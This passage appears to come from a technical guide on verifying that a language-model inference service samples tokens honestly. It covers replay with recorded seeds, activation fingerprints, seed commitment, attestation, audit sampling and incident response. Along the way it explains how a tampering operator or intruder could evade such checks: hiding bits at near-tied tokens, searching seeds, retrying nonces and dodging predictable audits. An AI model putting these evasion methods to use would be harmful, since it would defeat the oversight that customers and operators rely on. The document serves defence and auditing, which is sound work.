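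Replaying with the wrong seed still matches 76% to 85% of the tokens, because many tokens have a probability close to 1 and almost any draw selects them. A match rate of 85% therefore does not show that the server used the recorded seed.

To detect tampering, the auditor averages the scores over a batch of tokens and compares the average with those from honest batches. The next table gives the AUC, restricted to false-alarm rates below 1%, for Qwen3-30B-A3B when the honest batches came from mixed hardware. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

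| Fault | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.792 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stored attention data compressed to 8 bits | 0.537 | 0.718 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

The wrong-seed test is the most relevant to tampering, because a server that secretly uses a substitute generator also produces draws unrelated to the recorded seed. For the two smaller models, 100 to 500 tokens were enough to detect a wrong seed or 4-bit weights.

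The test missed the changed temperature because the honest servers varied too much. A server with the wrong temperature but the same GPU as the verifier matched 99% of the tokens, while an honest server on an A100 matched only 97%. When the verifier and the server used the same setup, the test reliably detected even this fault within a few thousand tokens.

Averaging can also hide rare tampering. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the averaged score missed a simulated sampling bug that occurs at only 1% of tokens, described in the earlier section on text tests. Karvonen and colleagues then set all but the most extreme 0.01% of scores to zero before averaging, and the test perfectly separated the buggy server from the honest ones at 10,000 tokens. An auditor looking for steered draws should use a score like this alongside the ordinary average.

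Replay also needs less data than counting words. In the earlier example of a sampler that steers one draw in 100 to C, counting words required 62,500 answers. Steering changes the token in 80% of the steered draws, which adds 0.8 percentage points to the mismatch rate. This excess reaches five standard errors after roughly 400 answers if honest servers mismatch 0.1% of the time, or after about 7,800 if they mismatch 2% of the time. These figures are optimistic because honest mismatches are more common where several tokens are likely.

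The hardware also determines how strong the evidence from a single suspicious token is. With Llama 3.1 8B on the verifier's own setup, fewer than 1 in 1,000 honest tokens scored as high as the 1.257 in the example. With Qwen3-30B-A3B on an A100, the rate was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, so a long honest answer would often contain such a token.

### Why honest runs differ

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.004, which the machine rounds to 1.00, and adding a second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

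An inference server adds up long lists of numbers in blocks, and how it divides them can depend on how many requests it is processing. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies varying batch sizes as the largest source of different outputs. This explanation comes from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which Willison (2025) quotes as saying that CPU servers have the same problem. In a test by the company that Karvonen and colleagues cite, Qwen3-235B produced 80 different texts from 1,000 runs of the same prompt at a temperature of zero.

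Replayed outputs differ more often on a busy commercial service than on an isolated machine. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed and arranged the answers as a tree that branches wherever they diverge. About 5% of the positions in the tree had more than one continuation, compared with 0.2% when they ran Llama 3.1 8B on their own machine.

Batch-invariant kernels remove this source of variation by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that these kernels control the numerical differences, while seeding the PRNG controls only the sampling. If the server and the verifier also share the same model, software and hardware, the auditor can require every token to match exactly.

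Replay also requires kernels that give identical results whether they process tokens one at a time, as the server does when generating, or the whole answer in one pass, as the auditor does. *Vosti* (2026) describes a system designed to guarantee this, along with identical results when the server reuses stored calculations, but only for a fixed deployment. Hardware differences may also become manageable. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports a method that sets the order of additions based only on the size of the problem. The outputs of the model's linear layers were identical to the last bit on A100, L40S and H100 GPUs for every size tested.

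Determinism slows the service down. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the original batch-invariant kernels had an overhead of about 61.5%, and the developers of SGLang, another inference engine, reduced it to about 34%. *CoRun* (2026) found that some individual operations took 2 to 6 times as long, and certain matrix multiplications up to 36 times as long. Both *CoRun* and *LLM-42* (2026) propose scheduling-based methods with less overhead.

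Using the slower deterministic mode only for requests that will be audited has two problems. *LLM-42* reports that a single deterministic request can force its whole batch onto the slower kernels, which cut throughput by 56% in one test. A dishonest operator would also know which requests will be audited and could tamper only with the others.

### How much can hide in permitted variation

An attacker who controls the inference server can hide information in the mismatches that the verifier tolerates. Rinberg and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how much they can hide. At each position, the verifier works out which tokens rounding could plausibly have produced from the recorded seed. If it would accept n tokens there, the attacker's choice among them can carry at most log₂ n bits.

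Suppose the check allows only one token at 98 of 100 positions and two tokens at each of the other two. The attacker can then hide at most 2 bits in the 100 tokens. Without the check, and with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, each position could carry 17.2 bits, or 1,720 bits in total, so the check leaves 0.12% of the original capacity.

Rinberg and colleagues tested four models on 500 prompts each. Their likelihood score labelled roughly 0.1% of honest tokens as highly suspicious, so they also checked each token's rank among the model's choices. A token that fails the likelihood test but ranks in the top eight counts only as suspicious and can carry at most 3 bits. With this addition, the limit for Qwen3-30B-A3B was below 0.5% of the full capacity. For a one-terabyte model, they estimate that stealing the weights through the service's answers would take more than 200 days instead of about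 one.

The paper gives the false-positive rate for this result as below 10⁻² in the abstract and as 10⁻² percent in the list of contributions. For 1,000-token answers, the first rate would allow up to 10 false flags per answer, and the second would mean one false flag in every ten answers. The lower rate is probably the intended one, because the paper's graphs use percentages.

A limit that makes stealing weights impractical still allows smaller attacks. If full capacity is 17.2 bits per token, 0.5% of it is about 86 bits over a 1,000-token answer, enough for a short password. An attacker who wants to influence the answer can do so only at positions where rounding makes two tokens plausible. For example, they can change "yes" to "no" only if those two words are nearly tied.

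The limit depends on several assumptions about the rest of the system:

- The verifier runs honest code and can't itself leak the weights.
- A log that nobody can alter contains every prompt, answer and seed. Otherwise, a compromised server could log the honest answer and send the customer a different one.
- The attacker can't predict which answers the verifier will check.
- The attacker has no other channel, such as the timing of the answers.
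- The attacker can't choose or influence the seeds.

An operator can detect widespread tampering by replaying a random sample of answers. If 1% of answers have been tampered with, replaying about 460 gives a 99% chance of including at least one of those. A sample is unlikely to catch someone who tampers with one answer in a million, so for high-stakes decisions the operator should replay every answer.

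### Activation fingerprints and proofs of inference

Some verification methods check the model's internal calculations instead of the draws. TOPLOC (Ong et al., 2025) records the 128 largest activations (internal values) from the model's last hidden layer. The verifier runs the model over the finished text and compares its own activations with the recorded ones.

An activation fingerprint doesn't reveal how the server chose the tokens. Suppose an operator wants the answer C and writes it in by hand. The operator then runs the genuine model over the text, including C, and records the activations. The verifier runs the same model over the same text and gets the same values. The match shows only that the model processed the text, not that the sampler produced it.

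Karvonen and colleagues developed a more compact fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, which multiplies the activations by a random matrix known to both sides. It detected 4-bit weights from two tokens. It did little better than chance at detecting a wrong seed, where its AUC at false-alarm rates below 1% stayed at about 0.51. An auditor can use fingerprints to check the model and Token-DiFR to check the sampler.

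A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check that a computation was correct without repeating it or seeing its private inputs. Generating these proofs is still far too slow for an ordinary service. According to figures cited by Karvonen and colleagues, a 2025 system needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. A 2024 system needed 986 seconds to generate a commitment and 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. For 2,000 tokens, those two steps would take about 23 days and 18 days. Proving one pass over the finished text, as in replay, might take much less time than proving 2,000 separate passes.

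Even a proof that took little compute would cover the sampler only if the proven computation included the random draw of the token. It would then show that the seed led to this token, but not why the operator used that seed.

### When the operator selects the seed

Replay can't detect that an attacker selected the seed, because the recorded seed is the one the model used and it reproduces the answer exactly. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees "degrade sharply" if an attacker can manipulate the randomness.

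Suppose a company asks a model to pick one of 16 entrants in a prize draw, and the model gives each the same probability. The operator wants a friend to win, so it tries several seeds and keeps one that makes the model pick the friend.

| Seeds tried | Friend's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3% |
| 4 | 22.8% |
| 16 | 64.4% |
| 64 | 98.4% |

Trying 2^k seeds gives the operator about k bits of influence. The chance that at least one of the seeds produces an outcome with probability p is at most 2^k × p, so the operator can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 2^k. The friend's win has a surprisal of 4 bits, so 16 seeds make it likely, but not certain.

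Because of this limit, the operator can't force a long, unlikely text. A phrase of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.01, has a surprisal of 133 bits, so the operator would need to try about 2¹³³ seeds. But many important decisions involve only a few bits of surprisal, and testing thousands of seeds for a one-token answer takes almost no compute.

An operator can also steer an answer first and then search for a seed that reproduces it. For a ten-token answer with an average surprisal of 1.49 bits per token, this takes about 31,000 attempts. A seed logged only after the answer is therefore very weak evidence that a short text wasn't steered.

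### Committing to a seed in advance

The remedy is to let neither side choose the seed alone. The operator commits to a secret value, and another party then contributes a nonce:

1. Before the request, the operator picks a long random secret, s, and gives the customer its hash, H(s).
2. The customer sends the prompt with a random nonce, n.
3. The server computes the seed by hashing s, n and the request number together, and generates the answer.
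4. The operator later reveals s to the auditor, who checks it against H(s), recomputes the seed and replays the answer.

The operator has to commit to its secret before it sees the nonce. Otherwise, it could pick a secret that gives a favourable seed, as the malicious entropy source described earlier does.

The customer can't choose the result either, because they don't know s when they pick n. This only works if s is long. If s had only 32 bits, the customer could hash all 4.3 billion possible values, find the one that matches H(s), and pick a nonce that leads to a favourable seed.

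An operator that reveals a secret after each request needs a new one every time. A verifiable random function avoids this. The operator holds a private key and publishes the matching public key. For each input, the private key produces one random-looking output and a proof that the output is correct. The input is the request number combined with the customer's nonce, and the output is used as the seed. Anyone with the public key can check the proof, but they can't compute the outputs for other inputs.

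Both methods need secure cryptography and some further conditions:

- The commitment or public key has to be on record before the operator learns the nonce.
- The party that supplies the nonce must not be working with the operator. In the prize draw, the company might be, so the entrants should supply the nonces, or everyone could agree to use a random number that a third party will publish later.
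- The operator has to fix everything else that affects the answer before it sees the nonce, including the model version, the temperature and any hidden instructions. Otherwise, it could keep the seed and try small changes to the prompt.
- A failed request has to keep its seed. If the operator can report two crashes and ask for a new nonce each time, it gets three attempts, and the friend's chance rises from 6.3% to 17.6%.

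Even then, the operator could rerun the request in different batches, hoping that rounding differences change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Deterministic inference would prevent this.

If the operator is honest but the inference server may be compromised, a simpler arrangement is enough. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that a separate trusted system hold a secret key and use it to derive the random numbers for each request. In the strictest version, the system releases the numbers for the next token only after the server has committed to the previous token, so the server can't search ahead for a useful sequence. This doesn't restrict an operator who controls the trusted system.

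### Practical obstacles

Many services don't let customers set or see a seed. Karvonen and colleagues want providers to accept a seed with each request and to publish their sampling method. Rinberg and colleagues recommend that services worried about theft not accept customers' seeds, because an outside attacker could use chosen seeds to help a compromised server. A seed derived from a commitment and a nonce could satisfy both groups, since the customer contributes to it without controlling it.

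Customers can avoid the problem by requesting a temperature of zero, which needs no seed, but this test can't detect tampering with the PRNG. Karvonen and colleagues tested five public services for Llama 3.1 8B this way in November 2025. The results for Groq and Silicon Flow were consistent with their advertised number formats, while those for Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference.

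Replay also requires the model's weights, so customers of a closed model depend on the operator or an auditor with access to run it. The auditor has to reproduce the sampler exactly. If llama.cpp skips a draw and the replay software doesn't, every later draw will be wrong. With speculative decoding, the server may need to record how it chose each token, because accepted and replaced drafts use different rules. Karvonen and colleagues outline such a check but have not tested it. On vLLM, giving every request its own seed switches sampling from FlashInfer to the exponential form, so an operator who wants replayable answers has to accept that change for all traffic.

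If the service uses a watermark, the verifier needs its secret key, as Rinberg and colleagues point out. But an outside auditor who has the key could forge the watermark or help others remove it. The operator can keep the key on a replay machine that reports only the scores, but the auditor then needs evidence, such as attestation, that the machine runs the agreed software.

Replay requires the complete prompt, and stored prompts can contain medical, legal or business secrets. An operator could encrypt the records and delete them after a short period, keeping only their hashes. In a dispute, the customer could supply the prompt and answer, and the auditor would check them against the hashes. For routine monitoring, Rinberg and colleagues suggest counting suspicious tokens under temporary pseudonyms and looking more closely only when a count passes a set limit.

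Finally, the auditor needs a reference machine that doesn't share the server's faults, such as a compromised library. The auditor should build the reference software separately, from reviewed source code. Rinberg and colleagues also suggest using a version from before a known intrusion, or several machines run by independent teams. The reference machine can be slower than the production server, so its operator can choose simpler code and keep the machine almost entirely offline. It should still use the same type of GPU where possible, because each hardware difference adds mismatches that the auditor has to tolerate.

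## Combining the checks for one inference service

No single check detects every way of tampering with a sampler, so an operator has to choose several and decide which to set up first. The example in this section is an invented service with invented figures. The service runs an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters on vLLM, using eight identical servers with one GPU each. It adds a green-list watermark and sends out one million responses a day, averaging 500 tokens each.

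### What each check catches

The table covers the four kinds of tampering and a failed entropy source. The replay column applies only to responses that the operator replays from an unaltered log.

| | Text tests | Source audit | Build checks | Attestation | Profiling | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable generator | Conditional: short or default seed | Conditional: auditor traces the seed to the sampler | Conditional: file changed after source review | Conditional: settings and seed path measured | Missed | Conditional: draws don't follow the logged seed |
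| Selected seed | Conditional: same bias many times | Missed | Missed | Missed | Conditional: whole answers discarded | Conditional: seed committed beforehand |
| Steered draw | Conditional: frequent, or unlikely tokens | Conditional: test copy does it too | Conditional: file changed after source review | Conditional: all sampling code measured, no later change in memory | Conditional: generator runs apart from the sampler | Caught, except at near-ties |
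| Altered probabilities | Conditional: frequent | Conditional: test copy does it too | Conditional: file changed after source review | Conditional: all sampling code measured, no later change in memory | Conditional: adds a kernel or a call | Caught, except at near-ties |
| Failed entropy source | Conditional: short or repeated seeds | Caught, unless the loss is partial | Missed | Missed | Conditional: engine switches to a fallback | Missed |

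Replay is the strongest check against steered draws and altered probabilities, but it misses bad seeds. If the entropy source failed and every request got the seed 17, every replay would still match.

Checking the seed log for duplicates can reveal that failure without using any GPU time. Among a million random 64-bit seeds, the chance of any duplicate is about 1 in 37 million, so one unexplained duplicate in a day's log is enough reason to investigate. With 32-bit seeds, an untampered service would produce about 116 duplicates a day.

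The watermark needs a separate check, and the operator can provide one by charting the daily average z-score of the replayed responses. If z-scores have a standard deviation of 5 across responses, the average of 10,000 has a standard error of 0.05. If someone replaced the watermark's keyed generator, the average would drop and the operator would notice the same day. But an attack that raised the z-score by 30 in one response out of 10,000 would move the average by only 0.003.

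### An order of adoption

This operator trusts its own staff and worries about a compromised library or an intruder, so it can start with the steps that take the least work, as long as each step comes after the ones it depends on.

| Step | Invented cost | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Give each request a secret 64-bit seed and log it | A day's work, 4 GB of logs a day | A log that the inference servers can't alter |
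| 2. Trace the seed from the entropy source to the sampler | Three days per release | A test copy that behaves like production |
| 3. Build from reviewed source on two machines and record the hashes | A week, then some hours per release | The reviewers and the compiler |
| 4. Replay 1% of responses | Half an hour of one GPU a day | The log from step 1, the clean build from step 3 and a secret choice of sample |
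| 5. Commit to seeds in advance | Two weeks' work | A nonce from someone independent |
| 6. Attest the servers | Up to two more servers | The chip makers and the hashes from step 3 |
| 7. Profile the sampler | A month to measure error rates | A clean baseline and an intact monitor |

The clean rebuild comes before replay because the reference machine needs software that doesn't share the production servers' faults. The operator could also write a second sampler for that machine, which would help detect a backdoor in vLLM's public source that a clean rebuild would reproduce. Karvonen and colleagues note that the core sampling logic is typically only a few dozen lines of code.

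Attestation comes late because of its overhead. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on auditing language-model services, cites an overhead of about 20% for confidential computing on NVIDIA's H100 GPU, which for this service would mean up to two extra servers. The software adds a little more. *OpenPcc* (2026) reports that a prototype combining CPU and GPU attestation for vLLM added a single-digit percentage of the GPU's forward-pass time to each request. An operator who trusts its staff can get some of the same protection by comparing installed files with hashes stored elsewhere. If its customers demand evidence, attestation should come earlier.

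Profiling comes last because nobody appears to have measured how well it detects a tampered sampler. But recording new network connections and newly loaded libraries takes little effort, and the operator can start at any time.

### Two combinations that close a gap

Suppose a server's attestation report contains the hash b8. The report proves that the server loaded a file with that hash, but not what the file does. Outsiders rebuild the public source and get a file with the hash 3f, but the rebuild alone doesn't show which file the server loaded. Comparing the two hashes shows that the server loaded a different file from the one built from the public source. If both hashes were 3f, anyone could trace the running software back to its source.

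Tinfoil, a company that runs models on confidential hardware, works this way. According to its *attestation architecture*, a file in a public GitHub repository lists the hashes of the firmware, the virtual-machine image and the model weights. An automated GitHub workflow creates each release, and Tinfoil records the release's measurements in a public append-only log. The weights need their own hash because the machine loads them after start-up and the processor doesn't measure them. A customer who doesn't want to rely on GitHub's build machines still needs someone to rebuild the release elsewhere.

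Replay and committed seeds also have to be used together. In the earlier prize draw among 16 entrants, an insider could try several seeds to help a friend and still pass replay. A commitment alone would fix the seed, but the server could ignore that seed and write the friend's name anyway. When the operator uses both checks, the insider can't change the seed or depart from it, and the friend's chance stays at 6.3%.

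The operator has to commit before the request arrives. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes cryptographic proofs that a provider ran the promised model, using one nonce from the customer and one from the server. The server draws a new nonce for every attempt, and Song states that the proofs don't stop a provider from retrying until it gets a nonce it likes.

### How many responses to replay

Suppose someone tampers with 1 response in 10,000, which makes 100 a day. An operator who replays a random 1% of responses checks 10,000 a day and can expect one tampered response among them. The chance of at least one is

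1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 = 63%

The chance rises to 86% after two days and 95% after three.

Guo and colleagues use the same formula and note that the number of checks depends on the share of bad responses, not on the service's volume. In their example, a provider cheats on 10% of requests and each check has a 1% chance of detecting a bad response, so a 95% chance of catching the provider requires about 3,000 checks. If 1 response in 10,000 is bad and the check is perfect, the same chance requires about 30,000.

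They assume that a cheating provider misbehaves on at least 10% of requests, since it gains little from using a cheaper model only occasionally. That assumption fails for a tampered sampler, because a provider can rig a prize draw by tampering with a single response. If the service handles 2,000 high-stakes requests a day, replaying all of them as well raises daily replays from 10,000 to about 12,000.

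False alarms determine how much work the sample creates. The next table assumes that replay flags every tampered response it checks.

| Per day, from 10,000 replays | False-alarm rate of 1% | False-alarm rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Untampered responses flagged | 100 | 1 |
| Tampered responses flagged, on average | 1 | 1 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1% | 50% |

A false-alarm rate of 0.01% per response is much harder to achieve than 1%. Any of a response's 500 tokens can trigger a false alarm, so the 1% rate allows only 1 false alarm in 50,000 tokens, and the 0.01% rate allows 1 in 5 million. Confirming the lower rate would take about 30,000 clean responses with no false alarms. A stricter threshold may also miss tampered responses. If it flagged only half of them, the daily chance of catching at least one would fall from 63% to 39%.

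The operator can instead keep the looser threshold and replay the 101 flagged responses a second time. The second replay should use the same type of GPU as the production server and repeat the calculation with several batch sizes, because running the same test on the same machine would probably reproduce the rounding difference behind a false alarm. If any run produces the suspicious token, the operator dismisses the alarm.

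If the second stage clears 99% of the false alarms, one false alarm a day remains alongside the one real case. If it clears only 90%, ten remain, which staff could still examine by hand. An attacker who changes only nearly tied tokens will evade both stages.

The attacker also mustn't know which responses the operator will replay. The operator can publish a hash of each day's log and only then choose the sample. In *VeriLLM* (2025), a system for inference spread over many computers, every computer commits to its results, and a hash of all the commitments then determines which positions to check.

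A single operator shouldn't copy this method directly. If the log's hash determined the sample, an intruder could change a meaningless detail in the log before publication, recompute the hash and repeat until the sample missed all 100 tampered responses. A random 1% sample misses all of them 37% of the time, so this would take about three attempts. The operator can prevent this by using a public value that appears only after the log's hash to choose the sample. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a paper on checking randomly chosen layers of a model, uses such a value, called a beacon. In its tests, the verifier rejected a proof when the beacon didn't match.

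### What to do on an alarm

If the second replay confirms a mismatch, the operator should disconnect the server without restarting it, because a restart would erase any function that someone had replaced in memory. Rinberg and colleagues suggest a more gradual response, which starts by limiting the output of the users involved, then isolates suspicious machines, reviews the cases by hand and escalates if separate systems raise related alarms. They designed this for the theft of model weights, which is slower when output is limited. A tampered sampler can do its harm with one token, so this operator should isolate the machine first.

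1. Preserve the evidence. Staff copy the disk image, the memory, the saved GPU kernels, the seed log and the affected prompts and answers, and store the hashes of these copies on another machine. On a confidential virtual machine, they have to capture the memory from inside.
2. Rebuild the software from reviewed source, and compare the result with every installed file and saved kernel.
3. Replay the flagged responses on independent hardware, preferably under another team's control and with the separately written sampler.
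4. Replay everything the suspect server produced that day. This is 125,000 responses, which would take one GPU about five to eight hours if replay runs three to five times as fast as generation.

The results can help to distinguish a fault from tampering.

| What the operator finds | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Small mismatches on one type of GPU, in all kinds of text | Rounding |
| Large mismatches on all servers since the last release, which the clean rebuild reproduces | A bug in the release or a backdoor in its source |
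| Repeated seeds after a restart, although all tokens match | A failed entropy source or a copied machine image |
| Installed files that differ from the rebuild | Tampering, or a repair that nobody recorded |
| Matching files, but a replaced function in memory | A plugin, legitimate or not |
| Large mismatches that favour one customer or outcome | Tampering |

Which server the mismatches came from is weaker evidence of tampering than which outcome they favour. With eight servers, the probability that ten confirmed mismatches would all come from the same server by chance is about 1 in 134 million, but a faulty GPU could explain the pattern as well as an intruder could. A fault can also favour certain tokens, as Anthropic's 2025 bug shows, but it is much less likely to favour the same entrant in one prize draw after another.

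### A customer who can't trust the operator

The plan changes if the operator is the suspect, because the operator controls the logs, the monitors and the reference hashes. A customer of the same service has these options:

| Check | Available to the customer? | What the customer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Text tests | Yes, but the watermark distorts them | Their own copy of the model |
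| Source audit | Only through an outside auditor | That the audited machine is the one in use |
| Build checks | Yes, if the operator publishes the source and build instructions | The source reviewers and the compiler |
| Attestation | Yes, if the service uses confidential hardware | The chip makers and the coverage of the measurements |
| Profiling | No, unless the attestation covers the monitor | The monitor's software |
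| Replay | Yes, with committed seeds | That the operator disclosed all settings and hidden prompts |

Replay with committed seeds should now come first, since the model's weights are public. Customers can keep their own copies of prompts and answers, so they no longer have to trust the operator's log. But if the operator adds hidden instructions to the prompt, customers lack the full prompt they need for a replay.

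The watermark is another obstacle to replay, because the customer doesn't have its key. The operator could switch the watermark off for customers who want to replay, but it would then know whose requests not to tamper with. An outside auditor who holds the key avoids this problem.

A customer who sends 1,000 requests a day can replay all of them. If the operator tampers with 1 response in 10,000 at random, the customer has a 63% chance of catching at least one case within ten days. If the operator targets this customer, detection will take less time. Replaying real requests is also safer than sending special test prompts because, as Karvonen and colleagues warn, an operator could behave properly only for requests at a temperature of zero.

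Attestation is the next choice, and the customer's software can check it before sending a prompt. Tinfoil's client library does this automatically. Cohere, an AI company, offers a program that checks the server's measurements against an approved policy and confirms that the encryption key belongs to the attested machine.

The customer has to find out what those measurements cover. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (Bednar, 2026) describes a service whose attestation left out the model weights and the serving software, so a tampered sampler in that software could have gone unnoticed. The service's gateway also built its code at start-up, and the attestation didn't show whether someone had added a key for remote administrator access.

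To settle a later dispute, the customer needs proof of what the server answered. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a signed receipt that links the model's identity and hashes of the prompt and answer to the attestation. To support replay, the receipt would also have to include the seed commitment.

If the model were closed, a cryptographic proof such as FlashProve-Next would probably be a poor substitute for replay. Song designed it mainly to catch providers who save computation, while keeping the weights secret. At its default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. A proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU, so proving a million responses a day at that rate would require about 5,200 GPUs running continuously.

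If an operator refuses to offer either committed seeds or attestation, the customer has only tests on the text, which can't settle a dispute over one answer. For a one-token decision, the customer can avoid the operator's sampler by requesting the token probabilities and drawing the token with their own random number. They can check the reported probabilities against their own copy of the model.
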